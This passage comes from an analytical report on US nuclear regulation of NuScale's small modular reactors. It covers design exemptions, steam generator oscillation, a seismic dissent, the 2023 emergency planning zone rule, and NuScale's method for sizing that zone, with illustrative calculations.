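A broken restrictor could damage several tubes, either through loose pieces or through stronger oscillations once the restriction is gone. The passive decay heat removal system also draws its heat through these tubes, so the train connected to a steam generator is lost if that generator fails. The NRC added that damage to several tubes could disturb the natural circulation of the reactor coolant and interfere with the ECCS. NuScale's accident analyses did not include multiple tube failures caused by a broken restrictor, and the NRC concluded that the company had not demonstrated compliance with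 General Design Criteria 4 and 31.

The NRC still called this an isolated issue. That description fits the repair, since a better restrictor or a validated method would not require changes to the rest of the plant. But it is an odd description of the hazard, because the reactor's ordinary cooling and its first line of passive cooling both use the tubes.

### The reactor building in an earthquake

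On 17 September 2020, six days after the staff approved US600, an NRC engineer filed an objection that did not become an unresolved issue. He filed it as a differing professional opinion, the agency's procedure for contesting a decision after management has made it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC Must Act to Ensure the NuScale Reactor Building Will Not Collapse* (2022) identifies him as John Ma, a senior structural engineer. Ma believed that the building around the modules and the spent fuel pool might collapse in the largest earthquake considered in the design, and possibly in a smaller one. He called the design "incomplete, with unknown seismic margin" and wanted it to meet the normal standards for non-nuclear buildings.

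Much of the case came to depend on averaging the forces in a wall. Engineers calculate the force in each small section, and the highest values tend to occur near corners and openings. Reinforced concrete can pass some of a local overload to neighbouring sections, so engineers may average the force over a wider strip. Suppose that each metre of a wall can carry 100 units of force and that four neighbouring metres have to carry 160, 100, 70 and 50. The average is 95, so the strip passes, although one metre is loaded 60 percent beyond its capacity. Whether the wall stands depends on whether that metre can yield without breaking until the others take up the load.

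A review panel rejected Ma's case in April 2021. Andrea Veil, director of the NRC's reactor office, agreed in May. She wrote that Commission policy "does not require the staff to verify with 100 percent certainty" that the building would stay up. Ma had asked for ordinary engineering practice, which does not offer certainty either, so she was answering a stronger demand than he had made. He appealed in June.

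In February 2022 the NRC's executive director for operations partly upheld the appeal. He found that the staff had not adequately documented why they accepted NuScale's averaging, and he told the reactor office to document the reasons and check whether this affected the design approval. The reactor office replied on 13 May that the averaging was acceptable, the approval could stand and the safety evaluation needed no supplement. The NRC certified the design on that basis.

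The reply gave Ma the technical reasoning that the appeal had found missing, but it came from the office whose decision Ma was contesting, and the building did not change. Unlike the three unresolved issues, the building's strength is now resolved for any utility that uses US600.

### Error reports for a design nobody is building

The certified design soon received another exemption, for a different reason. Designers use an evaluation model, a set of calculation methods and computer programs, to show that emergency cooling keeps the fuel within its temperature limits. The holder of a design certification must report any change or error in that model to the NRC every year, and within 30 days if it is significant. A change is significant when it shifts the calculated peak temperature of the fuel cladding by more than 50°F. Changes add up regardless of direction, so a 30°F increase and a 30°F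 decrease count as 60°F.

On 29 June 2023, four months after the certification took effect, NuScale asked for an exemption from both kinds of report. It said nobody had applied to build a US600 plant and that it did not expect anyone to. The NRC granted the request on 28 March 2024 in *NuScale Power, LLC; US600 Standard Design Certification and Standard Design Approval* (2024). The reports are meant to let NRC staff check that a design still complies. They were not necessary for that purpose because US600 had ample margin and no prospective plant.

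This is one of NuScale's easiest exemptions to defend. NuScale still has to estimate the effect of each error and keep a record that the NRC can inspect. Reporting resumes if a licence application cites the design or the model, so the exemption lasts only while no application relies on them. The drawback is that outsiders will not see errors as they accumulate, and a utility might face several years of them at once.

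### From 160 to 250 megawatts

Edwin Lyman complained in 2020 that NuScale was certifying one design and planning to sell another, and the company's later request proved him right. He told Utility Dive at the time that even the 20 percent power increase then planned, from 50 to 60 MWe, could have major safety implications. The module NuScale eventually submitted produces 77 MWe from 250 megawatts of heat, 56 percent more heat than the certified module.

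The core has the same number of fuel assemblies and control rod assemblies, so each fuel assembly produces more power. Without pumps, the flow also responds to the extra heat in a way that engineers can't scale up in proportion. The push behind the flow grows with the temperature rise across the core, ΔT, and the friction grows with the square of the flow, w. The heat carried away, Q, is proportional to w times ΔT. If the vessel's shape and resistance stay the same, then

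$$w \propto Q^{1/3} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta T \propto Q^{2/3}$$

With 56 percent more heat, the flow rises by only about 16 percent and the temperature difference by about 35 percent. Decay heat rises by the full 56 percent. The stock of short-lived radioactive material, which also matters for the emergency planning zone, rises by roughly the same amount.

NuScale raised the operating pressure to 2,000 pounds per square inch and redesigned the module for higher pressures. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor* (2025) describes stronger steels for the containment, narrowed passages that limit leakage from a broken pipe or an open ECCS valve, and a lower water level in the pool. Like the staff, the committee did a "delta" review, concentrating on what had changed since US600. It held 70 percent fewer meetings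 and wrote one letter on the design, compared with 28 previously. The staff issued their final safety evaluation on 22 May 2025, the day after that letter, according to the NRC's *NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval Documents*.

The basic scheme of passive cooling carried over, and so did many of the methods and test results behind it. Other findings needed a fresh argument or lost their purpose:

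| Matter | US600 | US460 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-grade power | Exempt | Exemption supported again, partly on other grounds |
| Keeping the core shut down with one rod stuck | Exempt | No exemption requested |
| Gas monitoring after an accident | Leakage unresolved | New equipment and a new exemption |
| Toughness rules for the reactor vessel | No exemption | New exemptions, based on a different steel |
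| Method for designing safety-related buildings | Accepted after a dissent | Separate method, approved in March 2022 |
| Steam generator oscillation | Unresolved | Time limit and tube inspections |

NuScale removed the need for gas monitoring by putting a passive recombiner in each US460 containment. The recombiner uses a catalyst to turn hydrogen and oxygen back into water. This keeps oxygen below 4 percent, too little for the hydrogen to burn, so operators do not have to open a line to measure the gas. The lower part of the reactor vessel is now austenitic stainless steel, which NuScale used to justify exemptions from rules on brittle fracture that had applied to US600's low-alloy steel. The added boron and extra riser holes made the stuck-rod exemption unnecessary, although the ACRS noted that the calculated margin to a restart was small.

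The building method appears in the NRC's *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval*. The staff issued the approved version on 3 March 2022, while the reactor office was still working on its answer to Ma's appeal. US460 uses steel-plate composite for at least its spent fuel pool walls, so neither Ma's criticism nor the reply to it applies directly to the new building.

Lyman was right that certification covered a design NuScale was not going to sell. His prediction about safety is harder to judge. The ACRS found that the calculated core damage frequency rose slightly while the frequency of a large release fell significantly, mainly because of the new flow restrictions on pipes and valves. But NuScale had said in 2020 that a smaller uprate would use existing margin, while the larger one required new materials, higher design pressures and several added devices.

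### Living with the oscillation

The steam generators were the main issue still open from the original approval. NRC (2022) listed the oscillation analysis and the tube supports among the significant issues in NuScale's draft application. NuScale submitted a method for predicting when oscillation begins, then revised it in its *Methodology for the Determination of the Onset of Density Wave Oscillations (DWO)*. The NRC staff would not start reviewing the method without test results to compare with the program's predictions. NuScale supplied data from 2022 tests at SIET, an Italian thermal engineering laboratory.

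NuScale no longer tried to prove that oscillation would never happen. Its application claimed a margin at normal power levels from 20 to 100 percent, but the ACRS expected oscillation during start-up, at low power and in other changing conditions. Under the new approach, a module may oscillate for a limited time while operators keep count:

- Operators compare the temperature of the hot reactor coolant with that of the steam. When the comparison indicates a reduced margin to oscillation, the time counts against an allowance.
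- Time also counts when the coolant averages below 520°F or when the steam is no hotter than its boiling point.
- The allowance is 2,840 days, or nearly eight years, over a module's 60-year life.
- The utility inspects every tube at the first refuelling, and after that at least once every 72 months of equivalent full-power operation. On the first module, it also inspects at least 20 percent of the tubes at each refuelling during the first 72-month period.

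In the NRC's *Reactor Coolant System and Connecting Systems*, the staff accepted the temperature limit but declined to approve NuScale's prediction program for general use. The Italian tests had not covered all the module's operating conditions, and the rig differed from the real steam generator in a way that NuScale had not fully accounted for. NuScale had also run the program outside the tested range. The staff could therefore say the limit probably gave some margin, but had no basis for calculating how much.

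If the limit is wrong, a module could oscillate for more days than its operators count. The staff accepted this risk because tube damage should have limited consequences. Isolation valves can close off a damaged steam generator, and if both trains of decay heat removal fail, the ECCS can still prevent core damage. When NuScale varied the assumed rate of tube breaks, its calculated core damage frequency changed little. In 2023 the NRC had worried that damage to several tubes might also interfere with the ECCS, so the 2025 decision depends heavily on the later finding that the ECCS would still work.

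The inspections are the better safeguard, because they find damage whatever the program predicted. Their weakness is that the interval depends on full-power operation, so a module that runs for long periods at low power, where oscillation is more likely, would go more calendar time between full inspections. That is unlikely for a plant selling steady electricity and more plausible for one that adjusts its output to offset changes in wind and solar generation.

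So the staff closed the question for the purpose of approval but left part of it to a utility, which has to write the procedures for detecting and stopping oscillation. NuScale also left the utility to show that reactor power stays stable from 0 to 100 percent. The ACRS expects the first module's start-up and early operation to provide further evidence that the approach works.

### Relief for one design at a time

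The NRC based each exemption on particular equipment. When the equipment changed, NuScale had to show that the reason for the exemption still held, and sometimes it no longer needed the exemption. Equipment changes also helped NuScale qualify for relief. US460 qualified for relief from gas monitoring and brittle-fracture rules because it has a recombiner and a stainless steel vessel, neither of which US600 has.

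The certification rule applies the same principle to a utility that alters the design. An exemption from Appendix G covers only the departure from the certified description. If the change would also violate one of the NRC's general requirements, the utility must justify a separate exemption under section 50.12 and can't rely on the exemptions NuScale obtained for the original equipment.

The US460 review was much shorter than the one for US600, so much of the earlier work evidently carried over. This partly answers the complaint that designers must go through the same review repeatedly. But a review limited to changes depends on someone recognising everything that a change affects, and the US600 reviewers missed the diluted water in the downcomer even when they were examining the whole plant.

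A utility that chose US600 today would still have to resolve with the NRC the open questions about shielding, gas monitoring and the steam generator tubes. To use the US460 recombiner instead of a gas monitor, it would have to depart from the certified design and get a separate exemption to remove the monitor.

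## How the 2023 rule sizes an emergency planning zone

Since 18 December 2023, companies that build small or new kinds of reactor have been able to calculate an emergency planning zone for their plant instead of accepting the usual 10 miles. The zone can end at the edge of the plant's land, or there can be no zone at all. The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) contains the final rule and the agency's reasons for it.

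### Where the 10 miles came from

In 1978 a joint task force of the NRC and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) worked out how far from a large reactor authorities should prepare to protect the public. In its report, NUREG-0396, the task force considered basing the distance on risk, cost-effectiveness or the range of possible accident consequences, and chose the consequences. It concluded that plans should reduce doses in any accident that could expose people off the site to more than the EPA's protective action guides, which are the projected doses at which the EPA recommends particular actions, such as evacuation.

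The task force took its accidents from a large NRC safety study of 1975. It used a core melt frequency of about once in 20,000 years per reactor, and it assumed that a major release could begin anywhere from less than an hour to several hours after things started to go wrong. With a zone of about 10 miles, three conditions held:

- The traditional design-basis accidents would not expose anyone outside the zone to more than the guides.
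- Most core melts would not do so either.
- Even the worst core melts would generally not cause immediately life-threatening doses outside the zone.

The 10-mile zone was therefore never meant to contain every dose above the guides. The Commission endorsed the approach in 1979 and wrote it into a rule in August 1980. The rule set a plume zone of about 10 miles for airborne radioactive material and an ingestion zone of about 50 miles, where authorities plan to keep contaminated food and water from people.

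The 1980 rule also let the NRC set distances case by case for gas-cooled reactors and for reactors with a heat output below 250 megawatts. Three plants had 5-mile zones: Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, a gas-cooled reactor of 842 megawatts, and two small boiling water reactors, Big Rock Point in Michigan (240 megawatts) and La Crosse in Wisconsin (165 megawatts). La Crosse had almost the same heat output as one US600 module, so a small core alone had not been enough to shrink the zone to the site boundary. A US460 module produces 250 megawatts of heat, which puts it just outside the old exception.

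In 1993 the Commission thought it premature to change emergency planning for advanced reactors, though it told the staff to stay open to simpler requirements for designs with greater safety margins. In 1997 the staff concluded that planning for passive water-cooled reactors should rest on the same basis as for existing plants, the consequences of a range of accidents, which kept the 1978 reasoning but not the distance. The Commission agreed to a rulemaking in 2015, and the NRC published a proposed rule in May 2020. Before the rule was final, the NRC approved NuScale's own sizing method, which could limit the zone to the site boundary, according to World Nuclear News' *US regulator approves methodology for SMR emergency planning*.

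Without the rule, developers would have had to ask for exemptions. The NRC wanted to avoid that because exemptions are unpredictable for the applicant and give the public little chance to take part. A company can still choose the 10-mile and 50-mile zones instead. The rule excludes reactors cooled by ordinary water that produce more than 1,000 megawatts of heat, but it covers reactors with other coolants at any size. In 2026, the NRC proposed opening this kind of planning to all reactor types.

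### Two criteria

Section 50.33(g)(2) defines the plume zone as the area that meets both of these criteria:

- The projected public dose is above 1 rem (10 millisieverts) over 96 hours from the release, considering how likely the accident is, its source term, its timing and the weather.
- Predetermined, prompt protective measures are necessary.

A dose of 1 rem is roughly what an American receives from natural sources in three years. It slightly raises a person's lifetime risk of cancer and causes no immediate illness. The 96 hours match what the EPA calls the early phase of an emergency, which generally lasts up to four days.

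"Predetermined" means authorities have decided in advance what to do, and "prompt" means they do it as soon as operators declare a general emergency, the most serious class. They act on the condition of the plant or on projected doses, without waiting for field measurements. This makes sense if a release might begin within an hour, but if it will not begin until the next day, officials have time to assess the situation before deciding.

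Because an area has to meet both criteria, a plant that could expose its neighbours to several rem might have no zone if the release came slowly enough. The NRC presumes that prompt measures are needed unless the applicant shows otherwise. To do so, the applicant has to compare how quickly possible accidents would unfold with how long it would take to assess the situation, notify the authorities and give them time to act.

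The rule does not say how much time is enough. The NRC gave an example from 1988, when it relaxed emergency planning for large reactors that were only loading fuel and testing at low power. Its analysis treated 10 hours between the start of an accident and a major release as a reasonable time for local authorities to respond without predetermined measures. The 10 hours is not a limit, and the case was unusually favourable because accidents during low-power testing are much less likely and much less severe.

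### Why "credible" disappeared

In the 2020 proposal, the dose criterion applied to releases from a "spectrum of credible accidents". Commenters asked the NRC to clarify the phrase, and the agency removed it, explaining that deciding which accidents are credible is already part of the safety analysis, which its staff review separately. Under the final rule, the dose calculation instead has to consider likelihood and source term, timing, and weather. The NRC added the criterion about prompt measures at the same time, to bring the rule into line with the 1978 report and the EPA's guidance.

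The change is an improvement because "credible" suggests a yes-or-no judgement made before anyone calculates a dose. An applicant could have argued that a severe accident was not credible and left it out. Applicants now weigh an accident's likelihood alongside its dose. But they still have to decide how unlikely an accident must be before it stops affecting the zone, and neither wording gives a number.

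### The method, step by step

The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors, Non-Light-Water Reactors* (2023), or Regulatory Guide 1.242, describes one method for sizing the zone that the staff will accept, in Appendix A. An applicant may use a different method if it can justify the choice.

1. **Choose the accidents.** The applicant starts from those in its safety analysis, both the design-basis accidents and the more severe ones. It also considers earthquakes and other external events, accidents in more than one module, and every other source of radioactive material that might require prompt action. It may leave an accident out because it is very unlikely or develops very slowly, with a technical justification.
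2. **Estimate each source term.** The estimate has to cover each radioactive isotope, where the release occurs, how long it lasts, its physical and chemical form, and how far the heat of the plume makes it rise. For design-basis accidents, the applicant may count only on safety-related equipment. For the rarer accidents, it may count on any equipment that would realistically work.
3. **Collect weather data.** The applicant can run the calculation for a range of conditions at the site, or use a single pessimistic set and show that it really is pessimistic.
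4. **Model how the plume spreads.** The method assumes a plume that travels in a straight line and spreads as it goes, with corrections for buildings, rain, settling and radioactive decay.
5. **Work out how people are exposed.** They receive radiation from the passing cloud and from material on the ground, and they inhale some of it. The applicant has to assume that nobody evacuates or takes shelter for the whole 96 hours.
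6. **Convert exposure to dose.** The result for each accident is a curve of dose against distance.
7. **Combine the accidents by frequency.** The applicant works out how likely a dose above 1 rem is at each distance, taking account of both the accident frequencies and the weather.
8. **Decide whether prompt measures are necessary.** The applicant compares the time before each release with the time needed to protect the public.

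In step 4, the simplest form of the plume model gives the concentration at ground level directly downwind of a release near the ground:

$$\frac{\chi}{Q} = \frac{1}{\pi\,\sigma_y\,\sigma_z\,u}$$

Here χ is the concentration in the air, Q the rate of release and u the wind speed. The two σ terms are the width and height of the plume, which grow with distance. Doubling the wind speed halves the concentration. On a clear night with light wind, the plume stays thin and the dose can be several times higher than on a breezy afternoon.

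Step 5 has to assume that nobody moves because the calculation determines whether anyone must plan an evacuation. Otherwise, an applicant could count on evacuation to bring the dose below 1 rem, then use that result to argue that no evacuation plan was needed.

Step 7 leaves the most room for judgement. The NRC asks that the results be consistent with the 1978 report and give similar confidence that the planning will be right. That report examined the probability of exceeding various doses after a core melt, down to 0.1 percent. With a core melt frequency of 50 per million reactor-years, a 0.1 percent probability corresponds to 0.05 events per million reactor-years. The guide does not set this or any other figure as a limit.

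### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the 1 rem criterion and the 0.05 figure above. A plant has one module, and its land extends a quarter of a mile from the reactor. The applicant has identified three accident sequences. In sequence A, coolant leaks but the fuel stays intact. In B, the core is damaged and the containment leaks slowly. In C, the core is damaged and the containment is open to the outside. The table gives the dose in rem over 96 hours in typical weather.

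| Sequence | Times per million years | Site boundary (0.25 mile) | 1 mile | 2 miles | 5 miles | 10 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 64 | 8 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 0.25 |

The dose from sequence B falls to 1 rem at 1 mile, and the dose from sequence C at 4 miles. Sequence A never gives a dose of 1 rem off the site, however often it happens.

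The frequency of exceeding 1 rem at distance r adds up the sequences:

$$F(r) = \sum_i f_i\,P_i(r)$$

where f is the frequency of each sequence and P is the share of weather conditions in which its dose at that distance is above 1 rem. With only typical weather, P is either 0 or 1. Within 1 mile, B and C both count, and F is 3.2 per million years. Between 1 and 4 miles only C counts, and F is 0.2. Beyond 4 miles it is zero.

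If the applicant and the NRC agree to plan for any distance where F is above 1 per million years, the zone has a radius of 1 mile. This zone also meets the three conditions from 1978. The dose from the intact-fuel accident stays far below 1 rem, B makes up 94 percent of core damage, and the 8 rem from C just outside the zone is far below the few hundred rem that can kill within weeks.

Suppose the estimate for C was ten times too low, so the sequence actually happens 2 times per million years. F is then 2 out to 4 miles, so the zone should have a radius of 4 miles, which increases its area from 3 square miles to 50. The same mistake about A or B would not have changed the radius, because neither sequence produces more than 1 rem beyond a mile.

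Sequence C is the rarest and therefore the hardest to estimate. Analysts can check their figure for a coolant leak against operating records, but no such records exist for an open containment on a new design. Applying the 1978 conditions would not reveal the mistake either, because B would still account for 60 percent of core damage, so "most" core melts would still produce doses below the guides outside a 1-mile zone.

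The result also depends on the agreed threshold. If the applicant used 0.05 per million years, the figure derived from the 1978 report, the zone would have a 4-mile radius even before the error in C's frequency was corrected, and in typical weather the correction would not change it. But if calm air tripled every dose a tenth of the time, C would reach 1 rem at about 8 miles, with a frequency of 0.02 per million years as first estimated and 0.2 after the correction. Only the corrected frequency exceeds the threshold, so correcting the error would double the radius to 8 miles.

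The NRC's guide partly corrects for optimistic estimates. If the best estimate of a sequence's frequency is below the cutoff but the upper end of its uncertainty range is above it, the applicant should consider keeping the sequence in the analysis. The applicant must also retain the sequences below the cutoff and use them to check for cliff edges, where a small change in an assumption makes the consequences much worse. In the example, an uncertainty range of 0.02 to 2 per million years would be enough to keep C in the analysis. But the applicant could then include C in the total at its best estimate of 0.2 and still get a 1-mile zone. The guide requires applicants to identify and describe such uncertainties but does not specify which value to use.

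An uncertainty range also doesn't account for an accident sequence that nobody has listed. NuScale, for example, originally omitted boron dilution, and Lu's estimate of core damage from it was at least 1,000 times the company's total. A factor of ten is a small error by comparison. With a calculated zone, a mistake in one plant's risk assessment can weaken the emergency plan as well as the reactor's safety case, whereas with a fixed 10-mile zone it doesn't change where people have prepared to evacuate. I think this is the main drawback of the new approach, and it is largest where the calculation shrinks the zone to the site boundary.

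The timing of a release can override all of this. If C's release began 14 hours after the accident started, the applicant could argue that local authorities would have enough time to act and leave C out, which would keep the zone at 1 mile whatever C's frequency. If B were as slow, the plant might need no zone. For a passive reactor with a large pool, this may be a better argument than a very low frequency, because engineers can test how fast a module heats up more easily than how often a rare event happens. The argument still depends on working roads and telephones, which an earthquake that damaged the reactor might also affect.

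The licensee can also change the outcome by buying land, because the site boundary is the edge of the property it owns, leases or otherwise controls. If the utility in the example controlled everything within a mile, its 1-mile zone would end at the site boundary, and most of the duties toward the surrounding area would no longer apply.

### What remains at the site boundary

Section 50.160 contains the emergency planning duties for plants that use the new approach. Some apply to every plant, and others apply only if the zone extends beyond the site. A plant with no zone has the same duties as one whose zone ends at the site boundary, except that it does not have to describe a zone boundary.

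| Subject | Required of every plant | Required only if the zone extends beyond the site |
|---|---|---|
| Drills | Drills and exercises for the plant's own response team | Drills and exercises coordinated with outside responders |
| Warning | Notifying the organisations that may respond; issuing public information during an emergency | A public alert system; a time limit and a backup method for notifying outside organisations |
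| Protecting people | Protecting everyone on the site; recommending action to outside authorities when needed | Planned protective measures for the public; a study of how long evacuation would take |
| Assessing a release | Measuring radiation in and around the plant; estimating core damage and the size of the release | A means of projecting doses off the site |
| Facilities | At least one facility from which to direct the response | An off-site facility for coordinating with outside responders |
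| Going back | Plans for re-entering the plant | Plans for people to re-enter the zone |
| Outside organisations | Training to familiarise likely responders with the site; up-to-date contacts and arrangements | Documented arrangements with each responsible agency; state, local and participating tribal emergency plans |
| Wider hazards | Analysis of nearby facilities; a response for food and water | No further duty |

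The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) normally judges whether state and local plans around a nuclear plant are adequate, and the NRC relies on its findings. If the zone does not extend beyond the site, the NRC decides without FEMA's findings. Before issuing an operating or combined licence, the NRC must still find reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken.

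The remaining duties are performance-based, so the NRC judges mainly how well the team responds, and less whether its procedures follow a prescribed form. The operator sets performance objectives for each calendar quarter and keeps the results for the last eight quarters. One measure in the NRC guide is the percentage of opportunities that the team handles correctly. For example, a team that classified 18 of 20 simulated emergencies correctly would score 90 percent. The operator must also correct weaknesses that drills reveal, and hold an initial exercise within the two years before it receives an operating licence or, under a combined licence, before it plans to load fuel.

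The 2023 rule does not fix how often drills happen or what they cover, whereas the older rules set an eight-year cycle of exercises. An operator could choose easy objectives and a light schedule, but the NRC reviews both. The exercises also let the NRC see whether six people in a NuScale control room are enough for an emergency as well as for normal operation.

Local fire, police and ambulance services may still have to come to the plant, so operators must familiarise them with the site. The proposed rule would have required this only at plants with a larger zone, so the NRC extended the requirement to every plant. State and local organisations don't have to take part in radiological drills, but the operator may include those that ask.

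The NRC argued that the authorities around such a plant could protect people without a special radiological plan. Every state has an emergency management organisation and plans for all kinds of hazard, and the general skills used in a chemical spill or a flood also apply to a radiological release. This argument is fairly convincing for a slow release with low doses, but weaker for an accident left out of the zone calculation, because the neighbours would then need an evacuation that nobody had timed or practised.

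Every operator must be able to recommend protective action to outside authorities, but only an operator with a larger zone must describe how it would project doses off the site. An operator with a site-boundary zone might have to base its recommendation only on the size of the release and the radiation around the plant. Keeping a dose-projection program ready would cost little, and I see no good reason to drop the dose-projection requirement along with the evacuation study.

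### Food and water

The new approach has no ingestion zone. Instead, an operator has to describe the federal, state, local or plant resources available to detect contaminated food and water and keep people from consuming them. This applies even if the plume zone ends at the site boundary. The description has to cover taking samples, analysing them, and telling producers to stop harvesting or distributing food.

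The NRC dropped the 50-mile distance partly because contaminated food poses a risk over weeks and months, which gives authorities time to locate it after a release. The country is also better at tracing food than it was in the 1970s. A federal monitoring centre can now coordinate radiation measurements, and a federal advisory team advises on food and health. State officials can act before they have any results, for example by telling farmers to switch livestock to stored feed.

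As evidence, the NRC cited responses to three outbreaks of disease: *E. coli* in spinach in 2006, salmonella in eggs in 2010 and fungal meningitis in 2012. The meningitis outbreak is a poor example because its source was a contaminated injected steroid, not food. In the other two cases, authorities recalled the food after people had fallen ill. Radioactive contamination is easier to find, since instruments can detect it at once and the wind gives a good idea of where to look. The timing argument is stronger and would probably be sufficient without the outbreaks.

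### Neighbours and multiple modules

A small reactor may stand next to a factory that uses its heat, a desalination plant, a military base or another reactor. The operator has to analyse any hazard from such a neighbour that could interfere with its emergency plan. For example, a toxic gas leak might keep the emergency team from reaching the reactor. To prepare, the operator might arrange for the two sites to warn each other, add the leak to its list of emergencies, or plan protection for the neighbour's workers. The NRC has no authority over a chemical plant, so it regulates this hazard through the reactor's licence.

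These hazards can also affect the size of the zone, and the operator must assess the site's radiological and industrial hazards together.

The power limit for a small modular reactor applies to each module. The proposed wording was ambiguous, and the NRC added "per module" after a public comment. A twelve-module US600 plant and a six-module US460 plant therefore both qualify, although the US600 plant's total heat output is nearly twice the limit.

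The method makes up for this by requiring applicants to consider accidents in several modules at once. If an earthquake caused sequence B in four modules of the invented plant, the dose would be 4 rem at 1 mile and would not fall to 1 rem until about 2.5 miles.

Accident frequencies add across modules even when the accidents are independent. With six modules, C happens 1.2 times per million years somewhere on the site, which is above the threshold of 1, so the zone grows from 1 mile to 4. But the 1978 core melt frequency was per reactor, and an applicant might prefer to compare each module with the threshold separately. The rule refers to releases from "the facility", which I think favours counting the whole plant, as does the fact that people living nearby are exposed to releases from any module.

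### What the NRC expects to save

The NRC estimated that the rule and its guide would save the industry and the agency a net $7.98 million at a 7 percent discount rate, or $14.9 million at 3 percent. The higher rate gives less weight to savings that come years later. The agency also expected applicants' paperwork to fall by an average of 548 hours per response under Part 50 and 200 hours under Part 52.

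These sums are small for an industry whose plants cost billions. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Final Rule* compares the rule with taking no action. Without the rule, a developer could still have requested a smaller zone through an exemption, so the estimate probably includes little of the value of a smaller zone. A utility that doesn't need a 10-mile zone can consider sites closer to towns and factories, and it doesn't depend on the surrounding counties to write and practise evacuation plans.

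## NuScale's own zone method and the dispute over smaller zones

An applicant under the 2023 rule may use a sizing method other than the one in the NRC's guide. NRC staff accepted NuScale's method in 2022, about a year before the rule took effect. *Methodology for Establishing the Technical Basis for Plume Exposure Emergency Planning Zones* (2022), NuScale's topical report TR-0915-17772, describes the method. It covers only NuScale plants and only the plume zone, so it does not address contaminated food and water.

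The applicant collects every accident sequence in the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, drops the rarest, calculates the doses from the rest and sets the zone's edge where those doses fall below fixed limits. NuScale and the NRC staff disagreed mostly about which accidents to drop.

### Which accidents count

A sequence is one path through the PRA, from a starting event through the success or failure of each safety system to an outcome. Earthquake sequences have a separate test. The method keeps any other sequence expected to damage the core at least once in 10 million years per module. If the estimated frequency is up to ten times lower, the applicant keeps the sequence only if the 95th percentile of the estimate reaches that threshold. The method drops rarer sequences without checking their uncertainty.

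NuScale chose the threshold to match the range of accidents in the 1975 study behind the 10-mile zone. The company called the test conservative because it counts damage to the core, which often would not lead to a large release. An accident is also hard to divide into sequences rare enough to drop, because all the combinations of broken parts that disable a given system count as one sequence. But the method never adds up the sequences it drops. Twenty dropped sequences, each occurring once in 20 million years, would together damage a core once in a million years.

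The zone analysis includes the design-basis source term regardless of its frequency. This accident is a large release of radioactive material from the core into a containment that stays intact.

NuScale's figures for US600 suggest how much the threshold removes. In 2020 the company estimated a core damage frequency of 3 in 10 billion per module per year for accidents that begin inside the plant at full power. Even if one sequence accounted for that entire frequency, it would be more than 300 times too rare to keep and about 30 times too rare for the uncertainty check. If every sequence with a failed containment drops out, the method doesn't require a substitute. The zone could then depend on a release with the containment intact, plus whatever earthquakes and a few other hazards add.

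A frequency test also misses any accident that nobody has listed. NuScale's PRA left out boron dilution, but even the bottom of Lu's range for that accident was about three times the threshold. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards noted in *Safety Evaluation for NuScale Topical Report, TR-0915-17772* (2022) that several potentially risk-significant items were unfinished when the NRC approved US600, and that it expected the staff to evaluate their effect in any future review.

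NuScale's method also excludes sabotage and attack if the plant meets the NRC's security rules. It can exclude a spent fuel pool accident too if the water would take more than 10 hours to boil away, the stored fuel cannot start a chain reaction, and operators can detect leaks and replace the lost water. The case for excluding the pool is strong, because NuScale calculated that with twelve modules shut down and no cooling, the water would take several months to fall to the top of the wall that separates the spent fuel from the rest of the pool. The case for excluding attacks is weaker, because meeting a security rule does not guarantee that an attack will fail.

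### Three dose limits

The applicant then compares the dose from each remaining accident with a limit. NuScale's 2022 slides, *Emergency Planning Zone (EPZ), Licensing Topical Report (LTR), ACRS Subcommittee Meeting*, give the limits and exposure times.

| Accident | Dose limit at the edge of the zone | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Design-basis source term | 1 rem in average weather; 5 rem in unusually bad weather (95th percentile) | 96 hours |
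| Core damage, containment intact | The same | 96 hours |
| Core damage, containment failed or bypassed | 200 rem, as an acute dose | 24 hours |

The calculation places a person outdoors in the direction of highest exposure and, like the NRC's general method, assumes no evacuation. The zone extends to the largest distance that any of the three limits requires, and at least to the site boundary.

The 200 rem limit comes from the 1978 report, which used it as the threshold for early injury. It makes the method much less sensitive to the worst accidents than the general calculation in the previous section. In that section's invented plant, sequence C, with the containment open, gave 64 rem at the site boundary. If the two kinds of dose are treated as equal, C is already below 200 rem there and has no effect on the zone. Sequence B, with the containment intact, sets the radius at 1 mile. Making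 C ten times more frequent moved the edge from 1 mile to 4 under the general calculation with a threshold of one in a million years, but it would stay at 1 mile under NuScale's method.

NuScale's method is stricter than the 2023 rule on timing. The rule lets an applicant leave an area out of the zone if the release would come slowly enough, while NuScale counts slow releases from the reactor in full. The staff judged the method against the 1978 report, before the rule's two criteria existed, so a utility using it under the rule would have to show that the method meets those criteria. The 200 rem limit would be the hardest part to justify, since the rule's dose criterion is 1 rem for any accident, weighted by likelihood.

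### Several modules at once

The method counts a sequence as a multi-module accident if the starting event affects the whole site or spreads between modules, and if it also disables safe shutdown in more than one module. Unless an earthquake causes it, the combined accident must again have a frequency of at least once in 10 million years to be included. The method excludes unrelated failures that happen in several modules at once, which is reasonable because such a coincidence is very unlikely.

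Two choices in NuScale's method favour a smaller zone. First, the multi-module test covers only sequences kept after the single-module test, so an event just under the frequency threshold is excluded even if it would damage all twelve cores. Second, the threshold applies per module, which NuScale justifies on the grounds that the 1978 report counted per reactor. But a sequence with a frequency of 0.9 in 10 million per year for each module would happen about once in a million years at a twelve-module plant.

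### Earthquakes and the staff's conditions

Earthquakes are probably the largest risk to a NuScale plant, and they caused the main disagreement in the review. In Revision 2 of the report, from August 2020, NuScale proposed to ignore earthquakes that happen less than once in 100,000 years. This threshold applied to the earthquake itself, not to core damage. An earthquake that comes once in 200,000 years and damages the core one time in five would cause core damage once in a million years. Revision 2 would have ignored it, even though the method includes other accidents that damage the core as rarely as once in 10 million years.

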